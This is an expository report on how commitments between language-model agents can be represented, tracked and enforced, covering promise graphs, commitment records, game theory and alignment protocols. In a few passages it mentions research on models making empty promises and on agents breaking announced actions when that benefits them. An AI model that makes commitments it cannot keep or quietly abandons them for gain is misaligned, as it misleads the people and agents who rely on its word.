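# Promises between AI agents: how commitments can be represented, kept and enforced

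## What a promise between software agents is

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions. In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the choices. The model takes in text (instructions, messages, the results of earlier steps) and produces more text, some of which the surrounding software turns into actions such as querying a database or sending a file. An agent that works for one company often needs something from an agent that works for another, and the second agent may promise to provide it. A promise is an agent's public statement about its own future behaviour, made to one or more other agents.

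The rest of this report uses one example. A research agent, R, promises a writer agent, W, a table of 40 figures by 14:00. W promises an editor agent, E, a report by 16:00 if the table arrives. A different company owns each agent.

### Why W cannot simply order the table

Promises are unnecessary inside a single program, where one part runs when another calls it. R and W have no such call between them, most plainly because they have different owners. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, point out that engineers traditionally specify one machine with one locus of control, but no such machine governs independent parties. Their main case is American managed healthcare, where insurers, hospitals and doctors run their own information systems and follow their own private policies. An engineer can specify how these parties deal with each other and who is accountable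 to whom. For instance, a public funding agency may expect an insurer to refund a mistaken payment within 30 days, but the insurer decides when in that period to pay. Similarly, W's owner can hold R's owner to the 14:00 deadline but has no say in what R does before then.

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the assumption that agents cannot observe each other's insides. W therefore cannot see whether R has begun the table or whether R's operator has just given it something more urgent. If R is a language model, its operator is not much better off, because reading everything the model has written so far does not reliably predict what it will do at 13:55.

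Messages between agents can also arrive late or get lost. If R's reply is lost, R has made a promise that W doesn't know about. If W receives the reply and sends an acknowledgement, R may not know whether W knows that it arrived. Singh concludes in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that when messages can take any amount of time, exchanging them cannot in general produce mutual belief, in which each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. A scheme that requires mutual belief between R and W before anything counts as agreed will therefore not work over an ordinary network.

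The last obstacle is particular to language models. An instruction from W reaches R's model as more text in its input, alongside the operator's instructions and whatever else R has read. It may well change what R does, but it cannot determine it. Burgess calls an attempt to induce behaviour without prior arrangement an imposition, and compares it to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. He gives the receiving agent both the final say and the responsibility, so if R fails, W should have lined up a second source. That is good advice for W, but it seems rather hard on W as an account of who is at fault, because W had R's promise.

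Common ownership would only partly solve these problems. An engineer who builds every agent can try to make violations impossible. Singh calls this regimentation and grants that it generally removes the need to model commitments. But a single owner of R, W and E would still have three models that respond to prompts and a network that drops messages.

### Intention, promise, commitment, obligation, contract

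People use these five words loosely, and researchers have used some of them in contradictory ways. In the sense they have here, each adds something different:

- An intention adds a preference to a mere possibility: R has a plan to compile the table, and only R has access to it.
- A promise adds publication, because R tells W.
- A commitment adds a record of a debt, with R as debtor, W as creditor, and the table as the thing owed.
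- An obligation adds a demand that need not come from anything the agent said, such as a privacy rule that binds R whether or not R ever mentioned it.
- A contract adds enforcement from outside, for example a payment that R's owner forfeits if the table is late.

An agent can satisfy one item on the list without satisfying the earlier ones. For example, it can make a promise with no intention behind it. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) defines a promise as an *apparent* intention that someone has documented for an audience beyond the promiser. R's message to W therefore counts as a promise if R has a matching plan, has no plan either way, or even has a plan that rules the table out, which the paper calls a deception. This definition is convenient for language models because we can check whether the table arrived without first settling whether a model has intentions.

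An agent can also have a commitment without the matching intention. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to all 120 passengers, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If 20 people miss the flight, everyone else gets a seat. If more than 100 turn up, the airline pays compensation, but it still makes more money on average by overbooking. W could do the same by promising reports to three editors when it has time to write two, expecting that one of the tables will never arrive.

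Singh argues that a commitment should be defined without reference to the debtor's state of mind, because other people must be able to judge it. Suppose a friend promises someone a lift to the airport and does not appear. The person waiting can say that the friend violated the commitment without knowing whether the friend forgot or had an emergency, and can consider the excuses afterwards.

Researchers disagree about when a promise becomes a commitment. Suppose R offers the table at noon and W doesn't reply until 13:00. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi holds that the creditor must accept before any commitment exists; otherwise an agent could "commit" to harming someone, and a threat would count as a debt. Singh holds that the commitment exists from noon, just as a merchant's offer stands while the customer thinks it over. He argues that a creditor who dislikes a commitment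 can ignore it or release the debtor, and that a malicious agent could do the harm anyway. His definition also suits an unreliable network better, since R's commitment doesn't depend on a reply getting through. Between noon and 13:00 under Castelfranchi's definition, R has said something that sounds binding, but the record has no clear entry for it.

Promises are hardest to distinguish from obligations, because many philosophers and lawyers treat a promise as little more than a way to create an obligation. Bergstra and Burgess disagree. They argue that an obligation to do something cannot be the whole content of a promise, because some promises are deceptions and some concern the past ("I promise that I fed your cat"). But they accept that every promise has an obligation attached, possibly an empty one, so the disagreement is partly about words. Singh's distinction is more useful in practice.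 An active commitment corresponds to an obligation towards a particular party, but the parties can pass it on or cancel it. It also always traces back to the debtor's own messages, whereas a designer can simply impose an obligation.

Bergstra and Burgess use "commitment" for a private decision, which is nearly the opposite of Singh's usage. Singh once distinguished psychological commitments, which an agent has to its own plans, from social ones, which it has to someone else. Only the social sense matters for R, W and E.

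### A little game theory

R can fail to deliver even when its commitment is on record. Whether it delivers may depend on what R's side gains by delivering, and game theory has a small set of terms for describing those incentives.

A payoff is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for one party. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that W has also promised R something that costs effort, say a summary that R's owner needs. Each agent can keep its promise or break it. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, with R's number first:

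| | W keeps | W breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **R keeps** | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| **R breaks** | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

A best response is the action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the other agent does. If W keeps its promise, R gets 2 by keeping its own and 3 by breaking it. If W breaks its promise, R gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. Breaking its promise is therefore R's best response either way, and the same is true for W because the payoffs are symmetric.

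A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. The only one here is the bottom right cell, where both agents break their promises and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both kept them. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The prisoner's dilemma is one example. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, also uses three others, which are a trust game, the traveler's dilemma and a public goods game. It traces the practice of having programs play such games against each other to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of 1980.

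Now let both agents announce their actions first. If the announcements cost nothing and bind nobody, they are cheap talk. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measure the pull towards breaking such an announcement in a simple way. They take the best payoff an agent could get by changing only its own action, on the assumption that everyone else does as announced, and subtract what the agent would get by doing as it said:

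incentive to deviate = best payoff from changing alone − payoff from honesty

If R and W both announce that they will keep their promises, each has an incentive of 3 − 2 = 1 to go back on the announcement. If both announce that they will break their promises, that incentive is 1 − 1 = 0, so the announcements are fully credible but useless. Announcements don't change the payoffs in the table, so the equilibrium stays the same.

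Cheap talk can still be useful, though. Suppose R and W only need to use the same file format, and each gets 2 if they match and 0 if they don't. If R announces a format, W's best response is to expect it, and R then gains nothing by sending another, so a bare promise is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change. A loss of more than 1 for whoever breaks a promise would be enough, since breaking would then yield less than 2 against a partner who keeps its promise and less than 0 against one who breaks it.

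### From the Contract Net to language models

Computer scientists first met this problem in systems whose agents cooperated. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for the nodes of a network to share out tasks without a central controller. A node with a task announces it, idle nodes that can do it send bids, and the first node awards the task to the bidder it ranks best. The first node becomes the manager for that task and the winner becomes the contractor. A node can be both at once for different tasks. In Smith's worked example, a network tracks vehicle traffic, and node 25 can process signals but has no sensors. It announces a task, node 42 bids with a list of its three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract that names two of them. Smith's "contract" has no outside enforcement and little need for it, because all the nodes were working on one shared problem and a contractor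 had nothing to gain by winning a task and dropping it.

In the planning research of the 1970s, meanwhile, "commitment" meant a single agent's attachment to a course of action, according to Singh, and a good planner deferred as much commitment as possible. When research on multiple agents began in earnest in the 1980s, people tried to build commitments between agents out of mutual beliefs and joint intentions, and ran into the difficulty with networks described above. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and Conventions*, based coordination on commitments, which are pledges to follow a specified course of action, and conventions, which are ways to monitor those pledges as circumstances change. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor and the group in which they deal with each other, rather than as a mental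 state. Disputes are settled within the group. He also insisted that the terms for revoking a commitment matter as much as the terms for satisfying it.

Promise theory began separately, with CFEngine, a program Mark Burgess had written to manage the machines in data centres. Each copy of CFEngine ran autonomously under its own policies. Theories built on obligation and remote command fitted this design badly, and in 2004 Burgess proposed promises instead. The basic rule, in his words, is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." This is why W's promise in the example is conditional. W can promise E a report if the table arrives, but only R can promise that the table will arrive.

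Language-model agents have brought the question back and made it messier. A bid in Smith's network was a structured message with named slots, whereas a language model readily makes promises in ordinary prose, whether or not it has any way to keep them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that says it will remind the user tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. Other work from 2026 looks at what happens after an agent makes a promise it is able to keep. Shi and colleagues test whether models depart from the actions they announced when doing so benefits them, and *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examines whose word releases an agent from a promise.

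According to the blog post *When Machines Make Promises They Don't Mean*, current standards such as MCP and A2A specify how agents exchange messages and tasks but do not mark which messages are commitments. An earlier standard, FIPA ACL, gave messages a meaning from 1996 onward, but defined it by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which nobody could reliably check.

### What a scheme has to do

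Any scheme that lets W rely on R, and E on W, has to get through a series of tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Represent the promises, including the condition in W's, so that everyone can see who depends on whom.
2. Record what each agent owes, and update the record when the table arrives or 14:00 passes without it.
3. Check, before R says yes, that R has the data, the tools and the running time to produce 40 figures.
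4. Let the right party release R or change the terms, for instance if W turns out to need only 25 figures, and stop anyone else from doing so.
5. Judge whether R kept its promise, which gets difficult if 38 of the figures are right, and adjust the estimate of R's reliability for next time.
6. Make keeping the promise worth more to R's side than breaking it.
7. Catch a breach while R is still acting, where that is possible.
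8. Settle who answers to E if there is no report at 16:00.

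## Drawing promises as a graph

Promise theory represents promises as a directed graph so that everyone can see who depends on whom. Agents are the nodes, and each promise is an arrow from the agent that makes it to the agent that receives it. The fullest account is a textbook, *Promise Theory* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019).

### Offers, acceptances and what passes between them

In this notation, an agent is any part of a system that can change or act independently. Whoever draws the graph decides where one agent ends and the next begins. R could be drawn as one node or as three: a model, a search tool and a program that checks the figures. One node is enough for W's purposes, because W cannot see inside R.

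The label on an arrow is the promise's body, which has a type and a constraint. *Program Promises* (Aredo, Burgess and Hagen, 2007) describes the constraint as picking out a subset of all the behaviours of that type. R's promise has the type "table" and the constraint "40 figures, by 14:00". This constraint fixes the number of figures but leaves some freedom about the time, so a table that arrives at 11:20 and one that arrives at 13:59 both keep the promise. Every promise also has a scope, which is the set of agents that know about it. By default, the scope of R's promise is just R and W, so E doesn't know about it.

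No agent may promise another's behaviour, so R can promise to send the table but not that W will use it. W has to promise that separately. An offer promise has a plus sign and an acceptance promise has a minus sign:

- R → W: +table (40 figures, by 14:00)
- W → R: −table (40 figures, by 14:00)

The textbook defines accepting an offer as learning what it contains and intending to use it somehow. The table gets into W's report only if both agents keep their promises. In one of the book's examples of a bad match, a British passenger boards a flight that promises onboard power and finds that the sockets take only American plugs. The airline arguably kept its promise, but she can't charge her phone.

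When an offer and an acceptance differ, what can pass is their overlap:

what passes = what one agent offers ∩ what the other accepts

If R offers 40 figures and W accepts only 30 because its report has no room for more, 30 figures pass. But the overlap isn't always the smaller number, because ∩ stands for the intersection of two sets. If W accepts only figures about European countries and 25 of R's 40 qualify, the overlap is 25. If W accepts only spreadsheets and R sends a scanned page, the overlap is empty, even though both agents kept their promises.

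What each agent expects depends on which of the two promises it knows about. An agent that has seen only R's offer will expect 40 figures, and one that has also seen W's acceptance will expect 30. If R tells E about the offer and nobody tells E about the limit, E may leave space for ten figures that will never come. R knows the limit because W made its acceptance to R, so R can stop at 30. Burgess warns that a provider may otherwise use up its resources on something the receiver can't or won't take.

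An offer can also be labelled with the maximum number of receivers it can serve at once. The textbook gives the example of a car park that offers 10 spaces to 20 employees. This need not cause a problem unless more than 10 employees accept, and even then they could take turns. If W promised reports to three editors but had time to write only two, the graph would show three arrows leaving an offer with a limit of two, so the overbooking would be easy to spot, provided W labelled its arrows honestly.

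### Promises that depend on other promises

W's promise to E is conditional. The notation borrows the vertical bar from probability, so W promises +report | table, which means "the report, given the table". On its own this tells E very little, because E doesn't know whether anyone is going to supply a table. Under the rules in *Promise Theory*, nobody can assess a conditional promise until the promiser also promises that it is obtaining the thing it needs. The complete graph for the example therefore has five arrows:

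- R → W: +table (40 figures, by 14:00)
- W → R: −table (40 figures, by 14:00)
- W → E: +report (by 16:00) | table
- W → E: −table
- E → W: −report (by 16:00)

People are most likely to leave out the −table arrow from W to E, in which W tells E that it is taking a table from someone. This arrow and the conditional promise together amount to a promise of the report. Bergstra and Burgess treat the combination as similar but not identical to a plain promise, because E may trust a report that depends on a third agent less than one that W can write alone.

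Suppose that R never promised anything, and W only assumed that a table would arrive. If W made only the conditional promise and 16:00 passes without a report, E cannot say that W broke its promise. If W had told E that no table was coming, the rules would have reduced the conditional promise to an empty one, and E could at least have made other plans.

E is worse off if W also promised that it was taking a table. The graph E sees then looks exactly like the complete one, since W doesn't have to name its supplier. Only an agent that can see all the arrows around W can spot the mistake, because it would see a −table with no matching +table. E would have to ask W who the supplier is and then get a promise from R directly.

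Asking for direct promises is sensible in a chain of three, but longer chains need many more arrows. In Burgess's example of a shop that delivers through a courier, the shop, the courier and the customer need six arrows between them, two of which carry more than one promise. With N intermediaries, the number of arrows needed for full assurance grows roughly as N². In practice, people stop asking for more promises at some point and rely on trust.

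Conditions can also form a loop. If R will send the table once W's owner has paid, and W's owner will pay once the table has arrived, all the promises are in place but nothing happens until one side goes first without a guarantee.

### Commands and roles

W could skip all this and just tell R to send the table. That would be an imposition, which can be anything from a hint to a command, and which the textbook draws as an arrow with a fist. A command has an effect only if R has already promised to take commands of that kind from W. It doesn't count as an acceptance either. W can demand the table and then refuse to use it, like a child who shouts for a toy and won't take it, so "Send me the table!" does not supply the missing −table arrow. (Whether R's promise also creates an obligation makes no difference to the drawing.)

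*Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory* (2022), a page on Burgess's own site, puts the chance that an agent honours an imposition on time at 50% at most, compared with up to 100% for a promise. It gives no data or derivation for these figures, which are hard to believe for language models because developers train them to follow instructions. A defender could reply that this training amounts to a standing promise to accept instructions, but then no observation could count against the claim, because any command that worked would be treated as one the agent had already promised to accept.

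Roles in a promise graph are patterns in the arrows, so nobody needs to assign them. Agents that make the same promise share a role. If another research agent also offered tables, it and R would both be table suppliers, even if they had never communicated. Agents that receive the same promise also share a role, as two editors would if W promised reports to both. A group can hold a role jointly when all its members promise each other to coordinate. W is what the textbook calls a transducer, because it takes in one thing and puts out something made from it.

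Aredo and colleagues used this way of drawing to find a design mistake. In their example, some of a bank's employees are also its customers. A natural-looking class diagram, the standard picture of a program's parts, let these employees make privileged changes to their own accounts without breaking any of the diagram's rules. They redrew the system with each account as an agent that decides what to accept. An account accepts ordinary use from its owner, as long as the owner isn't presenting as an employee, and accepts privileged changes only from an employee who is not the owner. A dishonest clerk can still promise anything, but the account is responsible for deciding whether to accept it.

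### CFEngine

CFEngine is still the best evidence that promise theory can work at scale. The program, which Burgess began in 1993, installs software, tightens security settings and keeps the right programs running on large numbers of computers. After 2004 he redesigned its language around promises. A typical promise is that a named file exists, that it belongs to the administrator, and that only the administrator can change it.

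All the computers in a network can share one document of such promises. *Promise Theory* calls them proposals at this stage, since no outside program can force a computer to read the document. Each computer's copy of CFEngine reads it because of its own built-in rule, then picks out the proposals that apply, such as one labelled for Windows machines on Mondays. The copy compares the promised state of each file or program with its actual state. It acts only if they differ, making a repair or, if the administrator prefers, just issuing a warning.

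Each kind of repair has two properties, which Bergstra and Burgess write as equations:

repair(any state) = promised state

repair(promised state) = promised state

The first equation means that CFEngine can repair a computer without information about how it reached a bad state. The second means that repeating the repair does no harm, so each copy can keep checking and repairing indefinitely. An administrator who pushes one-off changes from a central console has no such assurance, because a change that is right for one starting state may be wrong for another.

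According to *Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory*, Facebook and LinkedIn built their data centres with CFEngine, and thousands of companies have used it or its descendants. This account comes from CFEngine's creator, and it doesn't separate the merits of the theory from those of the software.

It is also a limited guide to R, W and E. A file cannot repair itself, so one program on each computer keeps the promises of all the files there. Bergstra and Burgess admit that describing the files as responsible for their own promises is "somewhat fictitious". The computers normally take their promises from one trusted source, so they have little reason to break promises to each other. CFEngine can correct a file's permissions whenever it finds them wrong, but at 14:10 R can no longer make the table arrive by 14:00.

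### Robots that plan around each other's promises

Deadlines matter more in robotics, where researchers put promises into planning software. *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (Swoboda, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that choose which goals to pursue as well as how to pursue them. Normally such a robot considers a goal only when the conditions for it already hold. In the new design, a robot that starts on a goal promises the others that certain facts will be true when it finishes. Each promise is a pair (l, t), meaning that fact l will be true at time t.

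A robot may then take up a goal early, under this rule:

time at which all the conditions will hold ≤ time now + lookahead

The designers set the lookahead for each goal. If W worked this way with a lookahead of 20 minutes, it could start on the report at 13:45, because 14:00 is earlier than 14:05. With a lookahead of 10 minutes, it would have to wait. A lookahead of zero makes a robot ignore promises altogether, which is the closest equivalent in this design to refusing an offer, since there are no separate acceptance promises.

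In the running example, one robot starts a machine that refines ore and promises that the machine will be ready. The robot that has to empty the machine sets off at once. When it arrives, it stops relying on the promise and collects the material only after the machine is ready. If that takes too long, it abandons the goal and picks another. The same precaution would suit W, which can safely outline the report based on R's promise but shouldn't write sentences about figures it hasn't received. The design also keeps the robots from waiting for one another in a loop, because a robot makes a promise only when it begins the work.

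Swoboda and colleagues tested this in simulation, running each version five times with three robots that had to fill five containers and store them. The robots took 303 seconds without promises and 284.4 seconds with them, a modest saving of about 6%, because they set off early. The setting was favourable, since the researchers wrote the promises by hand and the robots formed a team with a single goal. The researchers don't report how much time is lost when a robot drives to a machine that never becomes ready.

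### A layered graph for language-model agents

A proposal from 2026 would extend the promise graph to language-model agents and record much more in it. As well as agents and promises, its graph has nodes for actions, assessments and results, and edges with labels such as "made by", "witnessed by" and "caused". It has six layers:

- Data: what information reached an agent, where it came from, and what its source promised about it.
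- Promises: what agents promised, and also what they considered promising but didn't.
- Assessments: each agent's own judgement of whether it kept a promise, alongside the judgements of witnesses, which may differ.
- Actions: what the agent did, and what constrained it.
- Decisions: the points at which an agent went ahead, renegotiated or backed out.
- Results: what came of it all, both compared with the promise and on its own merits.

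The proposal's main example is a research task that fails. Agent A is to search academic databases, B is to summarise what A finds, and C is to write a report. The table compares an action log of the failure with a promise graph of it. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

| Agent | Action log | Promise graph |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ran a search | Promised to search five databases in 60 seconds. Searched three in 75 seconds and judged the promise partly kept. Witnesses saw database timeouts. |
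| B | Attempted a summary and failed | Promised a summary within 200 tokens. Received incomplete results and could not promise a summary from them. |
| C | No entry | Never received a promise of a summary, so never started. |

An engineer with only the log would probably start with B, where the failure first appears. The graph shows that the failure goes back through B to A, and from A to the databases, so the sensible repair is to allow more time for the search or find a better source. C's row is the most useful part, because a log of actions would not show that C did nothing while it waited for a promise nobody had made.

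The comparison is a bit unfair because the log records so little. A decent log would include the number of databases searched, the search time and any timeout errors. But it would still lack A's targets of five databases and 60 seconds, unless someone had written them down.

The entry for B is also muddled, because B promises a summary and then can't promise one. The older notation avoids this by attaching a condition to B's promise to C, written as +summary | results from five databases. Those results never existed, so the condition was never met and B broke no promise. Without the condition on the arrow, a reader could easily record a broken promise against B.

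This is a design essay with no experiment, and the failed task is an invented example. In the proposal, agents would learn from such graphs, for instance that a promise to respond within 500 milliseconds earns more trust than a promise of 200 milliseconds that they often break. That is plausible but untested. The graph would also depend on agents to report why they did not promise something, and a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong.

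### Turning prose into arrows

CFEngine and the robots both use promises in a fixed format. A language model is more likely to write something like "I'll try to get you most of the figures by early afternoon." To draw that as an arrow, someone has to decide how many figures count as most of 40, when early afternoon ends, and whether "I'll try" is a promise at all. Promise theory offers little help with this. The *Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory* says that the theory "does little to formalize the promise bodies it refers to", and the rules about overlaps and conditions all operate on those bodies.

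According to Burgess, a small language, such as a set of military signals, can have precise meanings but cannot express much. A large language lets the speaker keep explaining, but each extra sentence may introduce a contradiction. Two small languages may also not translate fully into each other. In one of his examples, the commands PUT, GET and APPEND all translate into a language that has SEND, RECEIVE, SEEK, FORWARD and BACK, with APPEND becoming SEEK, FORWARD and SEND together, but the translation does not work in reverse. He adds that agents that share a language model do not necessarily understand each other, because each one responds to its own context.

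A developer could have another model read R's messages and draw the arrows. That model would need to distinguish a repeated promise from a new one. Under the textbook's rules, a promise that R makes three times is still one promise, and separate deliveries need separate labels. But if R writes "I'll send 40 figures" twice, it might be promising one delivery or two.

A more basic problem is that if W's software decides R's sentence means "at least 35 figures by 14:30", it has made a promise on R's behalf, which the theory forbids. In the textbook's terms, the arrow that W's software draws is only a proposal, and it becomes R's promise when R adopts it. So the software should send the arrow back and ask R to confirm it. Alternatively, R could fill in a form with fields for the type, quantity and deadline, much as bidders did in Smith's network, and use prose for everything else.

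Confirmation answers most of the objection but requires an extra exchange for each promise. It cannot show that R's model understood the form the way W did. The objection still applies to designs that skip confirmation. Neither Burgess nor the layered proposal measures how often a program would draw the right arrow from a language model's message.

### The burden on the receiver

The other objection concerns what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, the rule that the receiving agent has the final say and bears the responsibility. He argues that W, which is free to accept R's offer or go elsewhere, is the last agent that can protect the report from R's failure. He concludes that if R fails, "the downstream agent only has its own policy to blame".

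A graph makes it easy to see where W needs a second source, because a reader can count the plus arrows that could satisfy each minus arrow. W's −table has only one, from R. If W adds a second research agent, and each of the two delivers nine times out of ten, W ends up without a table once in a hundred times instead of once in ten, provided their failures are independent. If both agents use the same database or the same language model, they will often fail together, and W may pay for two agents but gain very little extra safety.

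*Promise Theory* treats fault more carefully than Burgess's later wording does. It separates causal responsibility, which depends on whether an agent was free to get the promised thing elsewhere, from moral responsibility, which it leaves to human judgement. It makes each promiser responsible for keeping its own promise, and it allows that a receiver may have no choice. In one of its examples, a doctor promises that some pills will cure a patient, and the patient is responsible for the outcome if they don't take them. That seems right, but only because the patient failed to act. If the pharmacy had supplied the wrong pills, few people would blame the patient for not using a second pharmacy.

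Legal liability aside, a rule that always leaves the loss with the receiver gives R little reason to be careful about what it promises. It also duplicates work. By the same reasoning, E should have a backup for W, and if each of E's two writers has two research agents of its own, four agents will compile tables for a single report. It would take much less work for R to warn W at noon that the table will be late.

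## Recording who owes what to whom

A promise graph shows what agents have said they will do. But whether W still owes E a report at 15:00 depends on what has happened since noon, such as whether the table arrived and whether anyone called the report off. Researchers in Singh's tradition therefore keep a record of each commitment and update it as messages arrive.

### A commitment from start to finish

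The record has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

This means that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes true. The running example needs two such records:

- C(R, W, ⊤, table by 14:00)
- C(W, E, table by 14:00, report by 16:00)

The symbol ⊤ stands for a condition that is always true, so R owes the table unconditionally. An antecedent may also be something nobody wants. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) gives the example of an insurer that commits to paying a driver's medical bills if an accident injures the driver.

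They also set out the states a commitment passes through. W's commitment is conditional from the moment W tells E about it. When the table arrives, the commitment becomes detached, so W now owes the report outright. The commitment is finally satisfied (many authors say "discharged") if the report arrives in time, and violated if it doesn't.

| Time | W succeeds | W fails |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | W promises the report: conditional | W promises the report: conditional |
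| 13:40 | Table arrives: detached | Table arrives: detached |
| 15:30 | Report arrives: satisfied | No report yet: still detached |
| 16:00 | No change | Deadline passes: violated |

Telang and colleagues build deadlines into the conditions. At noon, the condition "table by 14:00" is false but may still become true, after which it stays true. If 14:00 passes without a table, the condition is permanently false.

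In that case W's commitment expires. E gets no report and has no grounds for complaint against W. It can't complain to R either, because R's only creditor is W. W could close this gap with a second commitment to E, for instance to find a table elsewhere, or at least to warn E by 14:05 that none has come.

Either party can also end the commitment early. E, as creditor, can release W at any time, and nobody is at fault. W, as debtor, can cancel without fault at 13:00, before the table arrives, but if it cancels at 15:00, the commitment counts as violated. Allowing the earlier cancellation is rather generous to W, since E may have turned down another writer at noon.

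Chopra and Singh list two more operations: delegation, which replaces W with a new debtor, and assignment, which replaces E with a new creditor. Assignment is usually simpler. If E's owner assigns the report to a client, W owes the same report and only has to send it to a different address. Delegation is harder because the new writer has to agree. Telang and colleagues, like promise theory, hold that no agent can commit another. For E, delegation also raises the question of whether W is still liable if the new writer fails.

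The organisation within which the agents deal with each other imposes any penalty for a violation, and the record doesn't include it. For example, an online marketplace may close the account of a buyer who hasn't paid.

### Giving messages a meaning

W's language model could send E any number of sentences about the report, so both sides need a rule for which messages change the record. In a commitment protocol, the designer defines each type of message by its effect on commitments. In Chopra and Singh's example, a patient, Bianca, books an appointment with her physician, Alessia, who is already committed to sending a list of free slots if Bianca asks for one.

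1. Bianca asks for an appointment, so Alessia now owes her the list.
2. Alessia offers 14:00 and 16:00. This discharges her first commitment and creates another: if Bianca commits to one of the slots, Alessia will commit to it too.
3. Bianca picks 14:00. She has now committed to turning up, and Alessia owes her a confirmation.
4. Alessia confirms, and each of them now owes the other her attendance.

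Anyone who has these four messages and the definitions can work out who owes what. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) makes this a general requirement. Whether an agent was right to send a message must depend only on the messages it had already sent and received, not on its beliefs or on anything it couldn't observe.

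An auditor with W's message log can therefore check W's record. Under the older FIPA standard, the auditor would have to establish what W believed at noon. That is hard to do for a person, and for a language model there may be no clear answer.

Chopra and colleagues divide an agent into a reasoner that makes the decisions, a filter that checks each outgoing message against the log, and a third part that works out the resulting commitments. Only the reasoner needs to be a language model. The other two can be ordinary software, which could stop the model from mistakenly confirming a slot that nobody had asked for. This software can't make the model do the work it has committed to, such as compiling 40 figures.

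The auditor also sees only what the messages contain. If R announces that it has delivered the table, the record changes even if the file does not open. The designer has to decide whose announcements change the record. W is the obvious choice because it receives the table, but W also has a reason to deny receiving it, since its own commitment to E would then expire.

### When two records disagree

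R, W and E have no central record of what is owed. Each keeps its own record and updates it from the messages it has seen, so a delayed message can leave two agents with different records. *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) illustrates this with a bookseller, Alice, who offers Bob a book for $12.

In one case, Bob turns the offer down, which releases Alice. Before his message arrives, she sends the offer again. Alice sees her second offer and then Bob's release, so she concludes that she owes nothing. Bob sees his own release and then the second offer, so he concludes that the offer stands. In another case, Bob pays just as Alice cancels the offer, and their messages cross. Bob thinks Alice owes him a book outright, while Alice thinks she withdrew the offer before he paid.

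Two agents are aligned if, whenever the creditor infers that a commitment holds, the debtor infers it too. The reverse isn't necessary, because nobody will be let down if W believes it owes a report that E isn't expecting.

*Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) introduced the first method for reaching alignment. It required messages between any two agents to arrive in the order they were sent, and it guaranteed agreement only when no messages were in transit, which may never happen in a busy network. The method also let separate orders interfere with each other. If Alice owed Bob two books, he could infer a combined commitment to deliver both. Her attempt to cancel one book then had no effect, because the combined commitment was stronger. To restore agreement, Bob might have to release her from the combined commitment, which also erased the order he still wanted. With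 a million orders outstanding, he would have had to release her from all of them.

The 2015 method avoids this with a few rules:

- Every commitment belongs to a numbered transaction, and agents never combine commitments from different transactions.
- A cancellation or release removes the whole transaction permanently. Anyone who wants to renew the offer must use a new number.
- Once an agent learns that a condition or result in a transaction has come true, it adds no more commitments to that transaction.
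- The creditor tells the debtor when an antecedent comes true, and the debtor tells the creditor when a consequent does.

Messages can now arrive in any order. Chopra and Singh prove that the agents always move towards alignment, provided every message eventually arrives. In the first case, Bob ignores the repeated offer because its transaction has already ended. In the second, he drops the commitment when he receives Alice's cancellation.

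But in the second case Bob has paid $12, and although the two records agree that Alice owes him no book, neither requires her to return the money. Telang and colleagues would count a cancellation after payment as a violation, but they assume that messages arrive instantly, so a payment and a cancellation can't cross. A designer who allows for delays has to provide for the refund separately. The assumption that every message arrives is also hard to meet, because resending can make up for occasional losses but can't reach an agent whose owner has switched it off.

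### Telling the agents who weren't there

Even when no message is late, agents can disagree permanently if one of them is never sent the relevant message. Suppose R delivers the table by putting it in a storage service that notifies E but not W. E concludes that W now owes the report unconditionally, while W is still waiting for the table.

*Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for finding such gaps before the agents run. The designer supplies a list of messages the agents can send and a set of commitments defined in terms of those messages. Tosca then works out what each party needs to know and adds any missing messages. In the paper's example, a merchant must ship an item within five units of time after the customer pays. The customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive, so the merchant can't tell that the commitment has become detached.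 Tosca adds a message from the customer telling the merchant about the payment.

Under the rule behind these additions, if the creditor knows that a commitment exists, has become detached or has been violated, the debtor must be able to find out. Likewise, if the debtor knows that it has discharged the commitment or that the commitment has expired, the creditor must be able to find out. In the example, Tosca would add a message telling W that the table is in storage.

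Commitments can also depend on each other. In the same example, the escrow service owes the merchant the money once the merchant has discharged its commitment to the customer, so Tosca also adds messages that inform the escrow service of the shipment. King and colleagues prove that these additions never introduce a deadlock or contradictory information if the original protocol had neither.

Deadlines remain a problem because clocks differ and messages take time. King and colleagues recommend time limits about ten times as long as the largest clock error and message delay. By that rule, the two hours between W's table and its report would allow for delays of around 12 minutes. A promise to answer within five seconds over a network with two-second delays would break the rule, and the two sides could easily disagree about whether the agent had kept it.

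Tosca makes alignment possible but doesn't force it. An agent that is free to choose its actions can still fail to forward a message.

### Whether a promise needs an obligation

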